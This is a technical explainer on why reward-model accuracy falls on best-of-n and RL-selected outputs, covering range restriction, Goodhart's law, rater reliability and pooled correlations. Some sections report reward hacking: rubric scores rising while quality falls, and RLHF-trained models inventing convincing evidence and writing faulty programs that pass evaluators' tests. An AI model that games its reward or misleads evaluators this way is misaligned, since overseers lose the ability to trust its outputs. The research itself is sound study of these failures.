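The condition follows from the tangent rule, which takes the slope and the scatter to be unaffected by selection. If selection changes either of them, we need one more factor:

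tan θ (after selection) = W × u × tan θ (before selection)

W is the ratio of slope to scatter among selected outputs, divided by the same ratio among typical outputs. Each slope is that of the best-fitting straight line for its group, even if the true relation is a curve. The formula is exact for correlations whenever W is 1. For example, if slope and scatter both halve above a score of 1, the two changes nearly cancel, and accuracy on pairs of best-of-16 winners is about 65% instead of the predicted 66%.

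If W is below 1, accuracy falls further than the rule predicts, and a psychologist who corrects a correlation upward gets an answer that is too low. If W is above 1, accuracy is higher than the rule predicts, and the psychologist's answer is too high.

A developer can use W to measure how much the relation has changed. Suppose accuracy is 75% on typical pairs and 60% on best-of-16 winner pairs. The tangents are 1 and 0.32, and u is 0.54, so W is 0.6. This means that, relative to the scatter, a one-point difference in score predicts 60% as large a difference in quality among winners as among typical outputs. The developer can't tell from W whether the line became flatter or the scatter wider, and has to look at the average rating at each score to find out.

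### Tests on real scores

Psychologists have checked how much these failures matter by discarding the low scorers from complete sets of test scores and trying to recover the original correlation. *An empirical study of the accuracy of corrections for restriction in range* (Greener and Osburn, 1979) found that the formula was very sensitive to moderate curvature but not to fairly large differences in scatter. When the true correlation was between 0.60 and 0.80 (a pairwise accuracy of roughly 70% to 80%), the corrected correlation was always closer to it than the uncorrected one. Correcting did not help when the true correlation was between 0.10 and 0.25.

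Halving the slope has the same effect on W as doubling the scatter, so the tolerance for uneven scatter probably reflects how much the slope and the scatter each varied in the data. It need not hold for other data.

Gross and Fleischman used the achievement and aptitude scores of 913 schoolchildren to build six data sets, each with a curved relation, uneven scatter, or both. They simulated selection on the test being validated, on a second test, or on both, and kept between 20% and 90% of the children. When selection depended at least partly on the second test, the correlation corrected for selection was wrong by up to 14% of its true value with 90% of the children kept, up to 21% with 80% kept, and up to 37% with 70% kept.

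In five of the six data sets, the corrected correlation was still closer to the truth than the uncorrected one. In the sixth, the relation became steeper and less scattered at high scores. Both changes push W above 1, so the formula overestimated the true correlation, often by more than the uncorrected figure underestimated it. Gross and Fleischman concluded that whether to correct depends on the shape of the relation, which researchers can sometimes guess from experience with similar tests. Holmes later derived expressions for the size of the error under several common violations of the formula's assumptions in *The robustness of the usual correction for restriction in range* (1990).

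Slight departures from a normal distribution can make corrections for selection inaccurate. Johnson, Deary and Bouchard (2017), in *Have standard formulas correcting correlations for range restriction been adequately tested?*, used a representative group of 1,208 Scottish children born in 1936, some of whom were tested again at age 77. Those who returned were not typical of the whole group, and correcting their correlations did not reproduce the known values for the full group. The errors also differed between two highly correlated ability tests. Both tests had score distributions that would not normally worry a researcher. Johnson and colleagues traced the errors to slight skew and to tails slightly different from those of a normal curve, and found much the same in simulated selection on 42 other ability tests.

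These studies estimate accuracy for everyone from data on selected people, while a developer does the reverse, predicting accuracy on selected outputs from data on typical ones. This gives the developer an advantage, because typical outputs cover the whole range of scores and can show any curve in the relation between score and quality. But best-of-16 keeps only one output in sixteen, a stricter selection than any Gross and Fleischman tried, so predictions for it depend heavily on high scores, where there are the fewest typical outputs.

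### Errors with heavy tails

The relation between score and quality can change at high scores even if the reward model's errors are independent of quality. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat a score as true quality plus an independent error, and calculate how the average quality of outputs scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. The result depends on how often extreme errors occur.

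A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors have a heavy tail (strictly, a slightly stronger condition) and the tail of quality is sufficiently lighter, the average quality of outputs scoring above the threshold returns to that of typical outputs as the threshold increases. But if the tail of the errors is much thinner than an exponential curve, as it is for normally distributed errors, and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit as the threshold increases.

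The table below gives the average quality of outputs with a given score. Quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The errors follow either a normal distribution with the same standard deviation or Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard example of a heavy-tailed distribution. Scores and quality are measured relative to the average output.

| Score | Average quality, normal errors | Average quality, heavy-tailed errors |
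|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

If quality and error are both normally distributed, a score of 10 is far more likely to come from a quality of 5 and an error of 5 than from an average output with an error of 10, because one very extreme value is much rarer than two moderately extreme ones. If errors instead follow the t-distribution, they exceed 10 about once in a thousand outputs, while quality exceeds 5 less than once in three million. An output that scores 10 is then almost certainly an ordinary one that the reward model badly overrated.

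In reinforcement learning, the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model doesn't rule this out. A language model can raise its average score by about c if it produces outputs scoring above a very high value t with probability c/t. If the scores have heavy tails, the penalty for this shrinks toward zero as t grows, and the other outputs hardly change. Kwa and colleagues don't expect training to find exactly this solution, because many other solutions also score highly.

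The researchers looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, gave approximately normally distributed scores to 16,000 outputs from a Llama chat model. Its scores for random strings of tokens didn't clearly show whether the tail was heavy. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores, and the best one they found scored about two points above an average output. The language model was so unlikely to write that sequence that producing it even 1% of the time would have required a large drift from its original behavior.

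This is fairly good evidence against heavy tails in that model at the sample sizes people use for best-of-n. It is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, which can produce outputs that no sample of 16,000 would contain. Two reward models are also a small sample.

If the errors were thin-tailed and independent of quality, selecting for higher scores would always raise average quality. Since quality sometimes falls in practice, Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality. They give an example in which a mild dependence is enough to make quality fall. Quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores outputs perfectly, except that it adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 to those within one standard deviation of average quality. The errors average zero at every level of quality, and none has a heavy tail. But about 97%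 of the outputs that score above 3 are of near-average quality and have a large positive error. Raising the score threshold from 1 to 3 lowers the average quality of the outputs above it from 0.74 to 0.34. Much higher thresholds raise the average again, but never above 1.

A reward model that recognizes clearly good and clearly bad answers but is unsure about the rest would have errors of roughly this kind.

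### Two kinds of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides such failures into four kinds, two of which can arise from selection alone.

In regressional Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus normally distributed noise. Selecting for a high measure still improves the goal, but it also selects for noise, so the goal falls short of the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this shortfall unavoidable with any inexact measure.

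In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches a region where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. Someone may have learned the relation from too few or too ordinary cases, using a simple approximation that works well for those cases but fails elsewhere. The relation itself can also change beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind is faster than the gauge was designed to measure.

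The remaining kinds, causal and adversarial Goodhart, require someone to intervene in the system or to game the measure.

Range restriction and regressional Goodhart both arise when quality scatters around a line relating it to score. The scatter makes a selected output's score overstate its quality and makes selected outputs hard to tell apart. Both effects can occur even if the relation between score and quality stays the same at high scores. In extremal Goodhart, that relation changes. This can happen when a reward model is trained on too few excellent outputs, because it learns the relation mostly from ordinary ones.

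Heavy-tailed errors blur the distinction between regressional Goodhart and a changed relation between score and quality. As in regressional Goodhart, the score is still quality plus independent noise, and the reward model makes the same kinds of errors everywhere. But as the score increases, average quality rises and then falls. For a developer deciding how many samples to draw, this is a changed relation, because the decision depends on the average quality of outputs at each score.

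### Errors among the best outputs

A reward model can make many mistakes without harming the result if it makes them about outputs that selection would discard anyway. Zhang and colleagues turn this into a theorem about reinforcement learning. They measure quality by rank, from 0 for the worst typical output to 1 for the best, and assume that the score is a function of quality with the same even spread from 0 to 1. If training reaches the ideal balance between score and drift, the trained model's win rate against typical outputs is:

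win rate = ∫ q(s) e^(s/λ) ds / ∫ e^(s/λ) ds

Both integrals run from 0 to 1, and q(s) is the true quality of an output with score s. The drift from the starting model doesn't depend on which outputs get the high scores. When λ is 0.1, an output with the highest score has about 22,000 times the weight of one with the lowest, so the win rate depends almost entirely on the quality of the outputs with the highest scores.

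Zhang and colleagues compare reward models that rank the best outputs in reverse order with ones that rank the worst outputs in reverse order. If the reversed part is half of all outputs, either model gets a pair wrong only when both outputs are in that half. This happens in a quarter of typical pairs, so both models have 75% accuracy.

| | No errors | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
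| Accuracy on typical pairs | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Win rate, best-of-4 | 80% | 78% | 66% |
| Win rate, best-of-16 | 94% | 94% | 56% |
| Win rate, reinforcement learning with λ = 0.1 | 90% | 90% | 60% |

In Zhang and colleagues' calculations, a reward model that ranks only the top 10% of outputs correctly soon approaches the best possible win rate as training moves away from the starting model.

The assumption that the score is a function of quality is strong, because it means that equally good outputs always get the same score and every error is a systematic reordering. In real reward models, the scores of equally good outputs vary a great deal, so a poor output can also get a top score. That error is as harmful as a mistake about an excellent output, so the theorem is best read as a statement about outputs with high scores, whatever their quality.

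Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for each prompt. A language model checks which criteria an output meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. To refine the rubrics, they used another language model, GPT-4.1, to identify what distinguished two answers, then added that difference as a criterion. They compared good answers to refine some rubrics and excellent answers to refine others. They then trained a language model on each set of rubrics and used GPT-4.1 to compare its outputs with those of a stronger model.

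| Health prompts | Win rate against the stronger model |
|---|---|
| Original rubrics | 21.7% |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 22.4% |
| Refined with one pair of excellent answers | 26.5% |
| Refined with four pairs of excellent answers | 31.4% |
| Refined with four pairs of excellent, more varied answers | 34.4% |

The order was the same on general prompts, where the win rate rose from 31.3% to 39.7%, and on finance prompts, where it rose from 37.2% to 49.6%.

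Refining with one excellent pair raised the rubrics' agreement with GPT-4.1 from 40.3% to 45.8% on pairs of high-quality outputs, but only from 66.2% to 66.7% on pairs of low-quality ones. This fits the theorem, since the training result improved along with accuracy on high-quality pairs, while accuracy on low-quality pairs barely changed. Agreement below 50% on high-quality pairs is not evidence of a reversed relation, because ties counted as errors and the outputs in those pairs were probably more alike. GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so the experiment shows how well a rubric can capture GPT-4.1's preferences, and human preferences may differ.

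### When best-of-n is close to optimal

Sriraman and Block reach a more favorable conclusion about best-of-n, but their guarantee requires a very accurate reward model. Best-of-n can make any output at most n times as likely. If a reward model is badly wrong about one typical output in a thousand, best-of-16 will return such outputs at most 1.6% of the time. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the reward model's errors lower the win rate by at most about n times its error on typical pairs. Sampling too few outputs to find a good one also lowers the win rate, but this loss shrinks as n grows, so the best n balances the two losses.

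They also prove that no other way of choosing among sampled outputs can do much better in the worst case. Earlier theoretical work had found best-of-n suboptimal, but it measured average quality instead of win rate. The difference matters if selection occasionally returns a disastrous output, because disastrous and slightly disappointing outputs each count as one loss in the win rate.

For a reward model with 75% accuracy, n times the error reaches 100% at n = 4, so the bound gives no guarantee. The true error may be smaller, since some of the 25% comes from inconsistent raters. Even so, to guarantee that this part of the loss stays under 10% at n = 16, the reward model could be wrong about no more than 0.6% of typical pairs. Best-of-n often works much better than the bound implies, for example when the errors are normal and independent of quality, because the bound also covers the case where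 all the errors are among the highest-scoring outputs.

Sriraman and Block propose a variant that limits the loss from the reward model's errors. The developer fixes a fraction, say the top sixteenth by score, and returns a random output from that group. With 1,600 samples, the system would choose at random among the 100 highest-scoring. The loss is then at most about 16 times the reward model's error on typical pairs, however many samples the developer draws.

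Yu and colleagues tried to avoid unfamiliar outputs. They trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical outputs. The network's error is larger on outputs unlike those it trained on, so it measures how unusual an output is. They selected among 512 answers by the reward model's score alone, by familiarity alone, and by a combination of the two.

| Correct answers with 512 samples | School mathematics | Harder reasoning problems |
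|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5% | 1.7% |
| Familiarity alone | 80.3% | 22.1% |
| Both | 81.1% | 11.0% |

The familiarity measure contains no information about which answers are correct, yet it selected better answers than the reward model. On the harder problems, adding the reward model's score to it halved the share of correct answers. This supports the explanation that the reward model was overrating unusual outputs, which is extremal Goodhart. Those problems were probably too hard for the reward model to score reliably, so a drop this large should not be taken as typical.

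### Rubric scores that rise while quality falls

A rubric reward can rise without quality improving, even though its explicit criteria might seem safer than a reward model's single number. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained language models on medical and science questions with rubric rewards and found two separate ways this happens.

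The first is that the model checking the criteria makes mistakes. At regular points during training, the researchers asked three stronger models whether the outputs really met the criteria that the checker had just begun to credit. With a weak checker, the share of new credits that all three rejected rose from 39% at the start of training to 65% by the end on medical questions, and from 63% to 75% on science questions. A typical mistake was accepting an answer that met only part of a compound criterion.

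A narrower range of scores would not make the checker's credits less trustworthy, so the rise is evidence that the relation between score and quality changed. With a stronger checker, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upward. On an outside medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak checker performed best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger checker was still improving.

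The other problem is the rubric itself. When the three judges used the rubrics, they preferred the model trained on medical questions with the stronger checker to the original model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same judges preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

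About 90% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. After training, answers met 43% of the first kind of criteria, up from 28%, but the share they met of the second kind fell from 52% to 50%. Ordinary answers that cover more of the required points may well tend to be better. But a model trained to cover as many points as possible can do so by writing longer answers with more claims, some of them false.

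The judges without rubrics were also language models, and people might object less to long answers than they did. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link between the rubrics' emphasis and the fall in quality as a correlation. For the next experiment, they suggest reweighting the rubrics or adding criteria that penalize specific faults.

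## How far human raters agree on selected outputs

People who compare AI outputs often disagree with one another, which limits how often even a perfect reward model could agree with them. They disagree more when the outputs are alike, and selected outputs are more alike than typical ones, so the limit is lower for selected outputs.

### Reliability and the rater ceiling

The reliability of ratings is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between outputs. The rest is rater noise. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) explains that reliability equals the correlation between two independent raters' scores for the same items.

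Suppose ratings of typical outputs have a variance of 1 and a reliability of 0.60. Real differences then contribute 0.60 and rater noise contributes 0.40. Best-of-n makes the outputs more alike, but it doesn't use the ratings, so the noise stays at 0.40 and becomes a larger share of a smaller total:

new reliability = 1 − (1 − old reliability) / (ratio of rating variances)

The ratio is the variance of ratings after selection divided by the variance before it. For the reward model with 75% accuracy, scores account for half of the variance in ratings, and best-of-16 selection reduces that half to 29.5% of its original size. The ratio is therefore 0.5 × 0.295 + 0.5, or 0.65, so the new reliability is 1 − 0.40/0.65, or 0.38.

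A perfect reward model would give each output the average rating of a very large number of raters, but it would still disagree with individual raters because their ratings are noisy. Two raters' scores are correlated only because of real differences between outputs, so reliability is the product of each rater's correlation with those differences. Each of these correlations is therefore the square root of the reliability, and no reward model can have a higher correlation with a single rater. The table converts these correlations to pairwise agreement.

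| | Typical outputs | Winners of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of one rater | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Two raters agree | 70% | 62% |
| Perfect reward model agrees with a rater (the rater ceiling) | 78% | 71% |
| Reward model in the example agrees with a rater | 75% | 66% |

A reward model can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other, because comparing the model with a rater involves one noisy label instead of two.

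The tan θ rule already counts rater noise as part of the scatter, and the narrower range of scores lowers every row of the table, so the lower ceiling is not an additional reason for the fall from 75% to 66%. Raters are a separate cause only if they become noisier on selected outputs, in which case their agreement with each other would fall further than the reliability formula predicts.

Wang and De Boeck (2022) note the same effect in psychological experiments, where reliability is lower when the population is more homogeneous. The effect has also caused confusion about grant review. In one mock review of 25 proposals that had already won funding, the estimated reliability was exactly zero, and a later article cited the result as evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary. Erosheva and colleagues examined two sets of reviews, one covering all the applications to a single program and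 the other a random sample of applications to the US National Institutes of Health. The estimated reliability of a single reviewer's score was 0.37 in the first set and 0.34 in the second. When they included only roughly the best 70% of proposals, the estimate fell to zero in both sets.

Best-of-n should have a milder effect because it selects on a score that only partly predicts ratings, whereas Erosheva and colleagues ranked the proposals by the reviewers' own average scores, which directly removes differences in ratings. They also show that the usual estimate can be exactly zero by chance when each proposal has only two or three reviewers.

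The reliability formula assumes that raters are equally noisy at every level of quality. Erosheva and colleagues doubt that this holds for grants, where reviewers disagreed especially about proposals in the middle of the range. The formula overstates the loss of reliability if raters of AI outputs also disagree less near the top of the scale, and understates it if they find good outputs harder to judge.

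### OpenAI's summaries

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), a paper from OpenAI, reports how often raters agreed with each other and with a reward model on the same kinds of output. Paid labelers read Reddit posts and chose the better of two short summaries. The researchers trained reward models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters on these choices. They then used the larger one to train a language model by reinforcement learning, starting from a supervised model trained to imitate human-written summaries.

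The table shows how often different judges agreed on pairs of summaries from the language model before and after reinforcement learning. Standard errors, in percentage points, are in brackets. Both summaries in a pair came from the same model with the same sampling settings, so mixed pairs don't complicate these figures as they do Anthropic's.

| Who is compared | Supervised model | After reinforcement learning |
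|---|---|---|
| Two labelers | 70.8% (2.6) | 60.4% (5.9) |
| Larger reward model and a labeler | 69.7% (1.1) | 62.3% (2.1) |
| Smaller reward model and a labeler | 67.5% (1.1) | 57.4% (2.0) |
| The two reward models | 78.8% (1.0) | 71.4% (2.0) |
| Larger reward model and a group of at least three labelers | 77.8% (10.0) | 75.0% (9.8) |

The larger reward model's agreement with labelers fell by 7.4 points, about three standard errors, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Agreement between labelers fell by 10.4 points, but this is only 1.6 standard errors because the second figure is imprecise. Taken at face value, the labelers' figures imply that the rater ceiling fell from 78% to 69%.

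If the spread of the larger reward model's scores for each post had shrunk to about 57% of its former size, that alone would explain the model's whole fall in accuracy. Anyone with the reward model and both sets of summaries could check this by scoring the summaries, without hiring raters.

The agreement between the two reward models allows a rougher check. If the spread of the larger model's scores shrank to 57% of its original size and the relation between the two models' scores stayed the same, the models should agree on 70% of the new pairs. They agreed on 71.4%, which would imply that the spread shrank to 63% of its original size instead. With that spread, the larger model should agree with labelers on 63% of pairs, and it agreed on 62.3%.

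This suggests that the narrower range explains most of the fall, but the standard errors are large enough that the relation may also have changed modestly. The calculation also uses formulas that don't strictly apply to reinforcement learning. For the smaller reward model, Case 3 predicts about 60% agreement with labelers, slightly more than the observed 57.4%.

If the spread of scores did shrink to 57%, the reliability formula predicts that agreement between labelers would fall from 70.8% to 66%. The observed 60.4% is lower, but by less than one standard error. The labelers may have found the new summaries harder to judge, or the summaries may have become more alike in ways the reward model didn't measure.

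The new summaries were better on average. In a separate evaluation, labelers gave 45% of the trained model's summaries the top score of 7, compared with 20% of the supervised model's. When many summaries deserve the top score, there are fewer large differences in quality for labelers to agree on.

Carelessness probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement, because the researchers had similar difficulty agreeing. They agreed on about 80% of the easiest comparisons and about 65% of the hardest, which used two varied samples from a single trained model. When they discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. Discussion may have revealed details that one person had missed, but it may also have led people to conform.

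Stiennon and colleagues also tested their reward models on summaries of news articles, a task the models had not trained on. The larger model agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as labelers agreed with each other (66.9%). It still had room to improve, because 66.9% agreement between labelers implies a ceiling of about 75% on a model's agreement with them.

### What heavier optimization did

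In another experiment, Stiennon and colleagues used an earlier reward model to train a series of language models with different penalties for drifting from the supervised model. Labelers compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization against the reward model improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, the reward model predicted further gains, but labelers liked the summaries less. Eventually its predictions became anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences.

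The relation between score and quality must have changed, because a narrower range of scores can't make outputs worse, and independent rater noise moves the comparison toward 50% without reversing it.

The researchers describe examples from one of these models as long, low quality and full of idiosyncrasies, though still roughly faithful to the posts. That model had drifted much further than the one in the agreement table, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (the usual measure of drift) of about 250 compared with 14. The two results are therefore compatible, and the reversal doesn't mean the relation had already changed in the more lightly trained model.

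### Correcting for rater noise

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman published a formula for estimating what a correlation would be without measurement error. For noise in the ratings, it is:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the ratings)

The correction for attenuation, as psychologists call it, uses data from individual raters to estimate how well a reward model predicts the average opinion of many raters.

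*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models acting as judges with people who had rated answers in eight Indian languages. On whether an answer met the task's requirements, the models' scores correlated at 0.418 with a single person's ratings and at 0.519 with the average of three people's ratings. The models were the same in both comparisons, but averaging had removed some of the noise in the human ratings.

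The human raters correlated with one another at 0.474, so the average of three has a reliability of 3 × 0.474 / (1 + 2 × 0.474), or 0.73. The correlation with the average should therefore be higher than with a single rater by a factor of √(0.73/0.474), or 1.24. Multiplying 0.418 by 1.24 gives 0.52, almost exactly what Mukherjee and colleagues found.

The order of the corrections matters when selection has also narrowed the range. *Estimating Operational Validity Under Incidental Range Restriction* (Brown, Oswald and Converse, 2017) gives an example in which a test correlates at 0.30 with job performance among the people hired. Selection has halved the spread of test scores. The performance ratings have a reliability of 0.60 among those hired, which would be 0.69 among all applicants by the reliability formula.

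1. If we correct for noise first, we need the reliability among those hired: 0.30/√0.60 = 0.39. The range correction then raises this to 0.64.
2. If we correct for range first, 0.30 becomes 0.53. We then need the reliability among all applicants: 0.53/√0.69 = 0.64.

Both orders give the same answer. Correcting for range first and then dividing by √0.60 would give 0.69, which is too high.

A developer who predicts accuracy on winners can also underestimate it by correcting for noise with the reliability from typical outputs. In the earlier example, correcting for noise raises the reward model's accuracy on typical pairs from 75% to 87%, and best-of-16 lowers this to 78%. The developer would get the same 78% by correcting the 66% predicted on winner pairs with the winners' reliability, 0.38. Using the reliability from typical outputs, 0.60, would give only 71%.

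Raw agreement measures how often the next rater will share the reward model's preference, so it is useful for predicting the result of a human comparison. The corrected figure estimates how often the reward model picks the output that raters would prefer on average, so it is more useful for deciding whether to improve the reward model. Correction doesn't remove the effect of a narrower range, since the corrected accuracy in the example still falls by about nine points.

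OpenAI's figures show how uncertain accuracy can be after correcting for rater noise. The correction raises the larger reward model's agreement with labelers from 69.7% to 77% on the supervised model's summaries, and from 62.3% to 73% on summaries produced after reinforcement learning. The fall in accuracy then appears to be about 4 points instead of 7. But if the labelers' true agreement rate on the second set was 66%, one standard error above the measured rate, the corrected accuracy there would be 68%, and the fall would be larger than in the raw data. If the true rate was one standard error below the measured rate, the corrected accuracy would be about 100%.

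The comparisons with groups of labelers avoid most of this calculation and gave 77.8% and 75.0%. These are close to the corrected figures of 77% and 73%, but the standard errors are about ten points, so the confirmation is weak.

### When raters share the same mistake

The correction for attenuation assumes that raters' errors are independent of one another and the reward model's errors. If all raters prefer a confident tone, they will agree about confident answers, and the correction will treat that preference as a real difference in quality. A reward model trained on their choices will probably learn to give that tone higher scores. Selection can then favor outputs that score well with both the raters and the reward model without being better.

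In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens. They trained language models by reinforcement learning on two tasks with known answers: answering a question about a long passage and arguing for the answer, and writing a program. People then judged whether outputs from before and after training were correct, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

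| | People approving wrong outputs, before training | After training | Rise in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs, rewarded for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

Training barely changed the share of outputs that were actually correct, but afterwards the language models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers, and their faulty programs more often passed the evaluators' tests. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs and wrote slightly more tests than before, so they were not making less effort.

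The programming task shows why agreement can be misleading. The researchers chose two simple tests as the reward because their evaluators usually relied on simple tests too. The evaluators' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with one another, at 0.59 with the simple tests, and at 0.49 with the full set of tests that defined correctness. Correcting for noise raises the last two figures to 0.74 and 0.62. Judged by agreement with the evaluators, the simple tests look like a better measure of quality than the full set.

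*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, ICLR Blogposts, 2026) reported serious problems with Wen and colleagues' question-answering experiments. The code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to find the right answer, and the reward models were never given the passages. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to be correct, and the reward models could only score arguments by how plausible they sounded. Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that the limited information was part of the design, since real evaluators often cannot check a long source.

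Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with general chat preferences, using full passages and a newer language model that they asked to reason before answering. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they reintroduced the missing information problem but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly improved, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

The replicators did not repeat the human evaluations, the other question-answering setup or the programming experiment. About 30% of the programming problems were cut short, but that seems less likely to account for the whole effect. The replicators accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead people. The original results are best read as evidence that people can be misled when the reward cannot detect correctness, but they don't show how common this is in ordinary training.

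AI judges can share mistakes as well. Mukherjee and colleagues found that AI judges agreed with one another about as much as people did when rating language quality, with correlations of 0.356 and 0.357, but the AI judges' correlation with people was only 0.207. The pattern was similar when they judged whether answers contained made-up information. A developer who saw only the agreement among AI judges could mistake it for agreement with people.

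### How stable raters' choices are

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when someone changes their recorded preference. Fifty people chose between pairs of AI responses and then explained their choices. On 200 occasions, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants did not report 91% of these swaps, and many praised the response they had just rejected.

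The participants' original choices matched the existing labels in Anthropic's public data only 56.1% of the time, which is more direct evidence about reliability than the swap result. The swap result doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are arbitrary, because participants had made their choices before the swap and could no longer see the two responses side by side. People evidently have no strong preference to remember for some pairs.

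Wu also trained reward models after deliberately reversing some labels. Reversing 10% at random lowered pairwise accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences did far more damage than reversing the 30% with the largest. Raters are most likely to be inconsistent about close pairs, and selection makes close pairs more common. But real inconsistency should do less harm than these reversals, because an unsure rater would still choose the better output about half the time.

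Wu tested how reversed labels affect selection by using the reward models to choose among up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the chosen responses. As the share of reversed labels increased, best-of-n produced smaller gains. With half the labels reversed, the chosen responses were no better than random ones, but their scores from the reward model used to choose them still rose with every increase in n.

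## Test sets with a wider range of quality than typical outputs

Published accuracy figures often come from tests that are easier than choosing between typical outputs. For example, a test set might pair a strong language model's answers with a weak one's. Scores then vary more than among typical outputs, so the reward model agrees with raters more often. This is range enhancement, the reverse of range restriction, and u is above 1.

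By the tangent rule, doubling the spread of scores raises accuracy from 75% to 85%. The same reward model could therefore be 85% accurate on a benchmark, 75% on typical pairs and 66% on pairs of best-of-16 winners, even though it scores each output the same way in every test.

Leaving out close pairs has a similar effect. Suppose a benchmark's designers start from typical pairs and discard the half with the closest ratings, perhaps because they don't trust those labels. The reward model with 75% accuracy is more likely to order a pair correctly when the gap in ratings is larger, and across typical pairs its chance of doing so is spread evenly between 50% and 100%. That chance averages 63% over the discarded half and 88% over the rest, so the designers would publish an accuracy of 88%.

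In *Beyond Correlation*, Ragano, Becerra Martinez and Hines (2024) discuss restriction of range in models that predict how people rate speech and images. They simulated 1,000 points with a correlation of 0.80 and split them into three equal groups along one variable, which changed the correlation substantially. For normal data, Case 2 gives about 0.58 in the outer groups and 0.31 in the middle one. They propose counting only pairs whose human ratings differ significantly. This makes results from different test sets easier to compare, but it removes the close pairs that selection makes more common, so it would overstate accuracy on selected outputs.

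### Pooling answers to different prompts

Combining outputs from many prompts can also widen a test set's range of quality. For example, a scorer might rate three answers to an easy question and three to a hard one.

| Question | Score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 7 | 8 |
| Easy | 8 | 9 |
| Easy | 9 | 7 |
| Hard | 1 | 2 |
| Hard | 2 | 3 |
| Hard | 3 | 1 |

Across all six answers, scores and ratings correlate at 0.90 because answers to the easier question get both higher scores and higher ratings. Within each question, the correlation is −0.5, and choosing the highest-scoring answer would return the worst one for both questions.

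To calculate a within-prompt correlation for a whole data set, we subtract each prompt's average score from its scores and its average rating from its ratings, then correlate the differences. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, compared this with the pooled correlation on 5,000 prompts from a public chat service, with four answers to each. GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, scored each answer from 0 to 100. The pooled correlation between its scores and the reference labels was 0.47, but the within-prompt correlation was 0.27.

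Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. The pooled correlation is a weighted sum:

pooled correlation = r(between) × √(0.74 × 0.81) + r(within) × √(0.26 × 0.19)

The second weight is 0.22, so agreement within prompts contributes only 0.27 × 0.22, or 0.06, to the total of 0.47. The other 0.41 comes from agreement about which prompts received better answers, which doesn't help in choosing among answers to one prompt.

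The gap between the pooled and within-prompt correlations is smaller when most of the variation is within prompts. On 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, all labelled right or wrong, differences between problems made up only 30% of the variance in the labels. The pooled correlation was 0.38 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.30.

Pooling could also lower the correlation for a trained reward model, because its average score for each prompt is arbitrary. Pairwise accuracy avoids this problem when both outputs in a pair answer the same prompt.

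### How much a selector gains

Landesberg also measured how much choosing by GPT-5's score improved on choosing at random. The gain was 21% of the largest possible gain, which would come from always choosing the answer with the highest label. The answer GPT-5 scored highest was the best of the four for 32% of prompts, compared with 25% for a random choice.

The best-of-n calculation predicts a result of this size. In that calculation, the winner's average quality is its average score times R, the within-prompt correlation. R is 1 for a perfect selector, so the share of the possible gain that a selector achieves should equal its R. Landesberg tested five other language models as judges on 500 of the prompts, and their results are close to this prediction.

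| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
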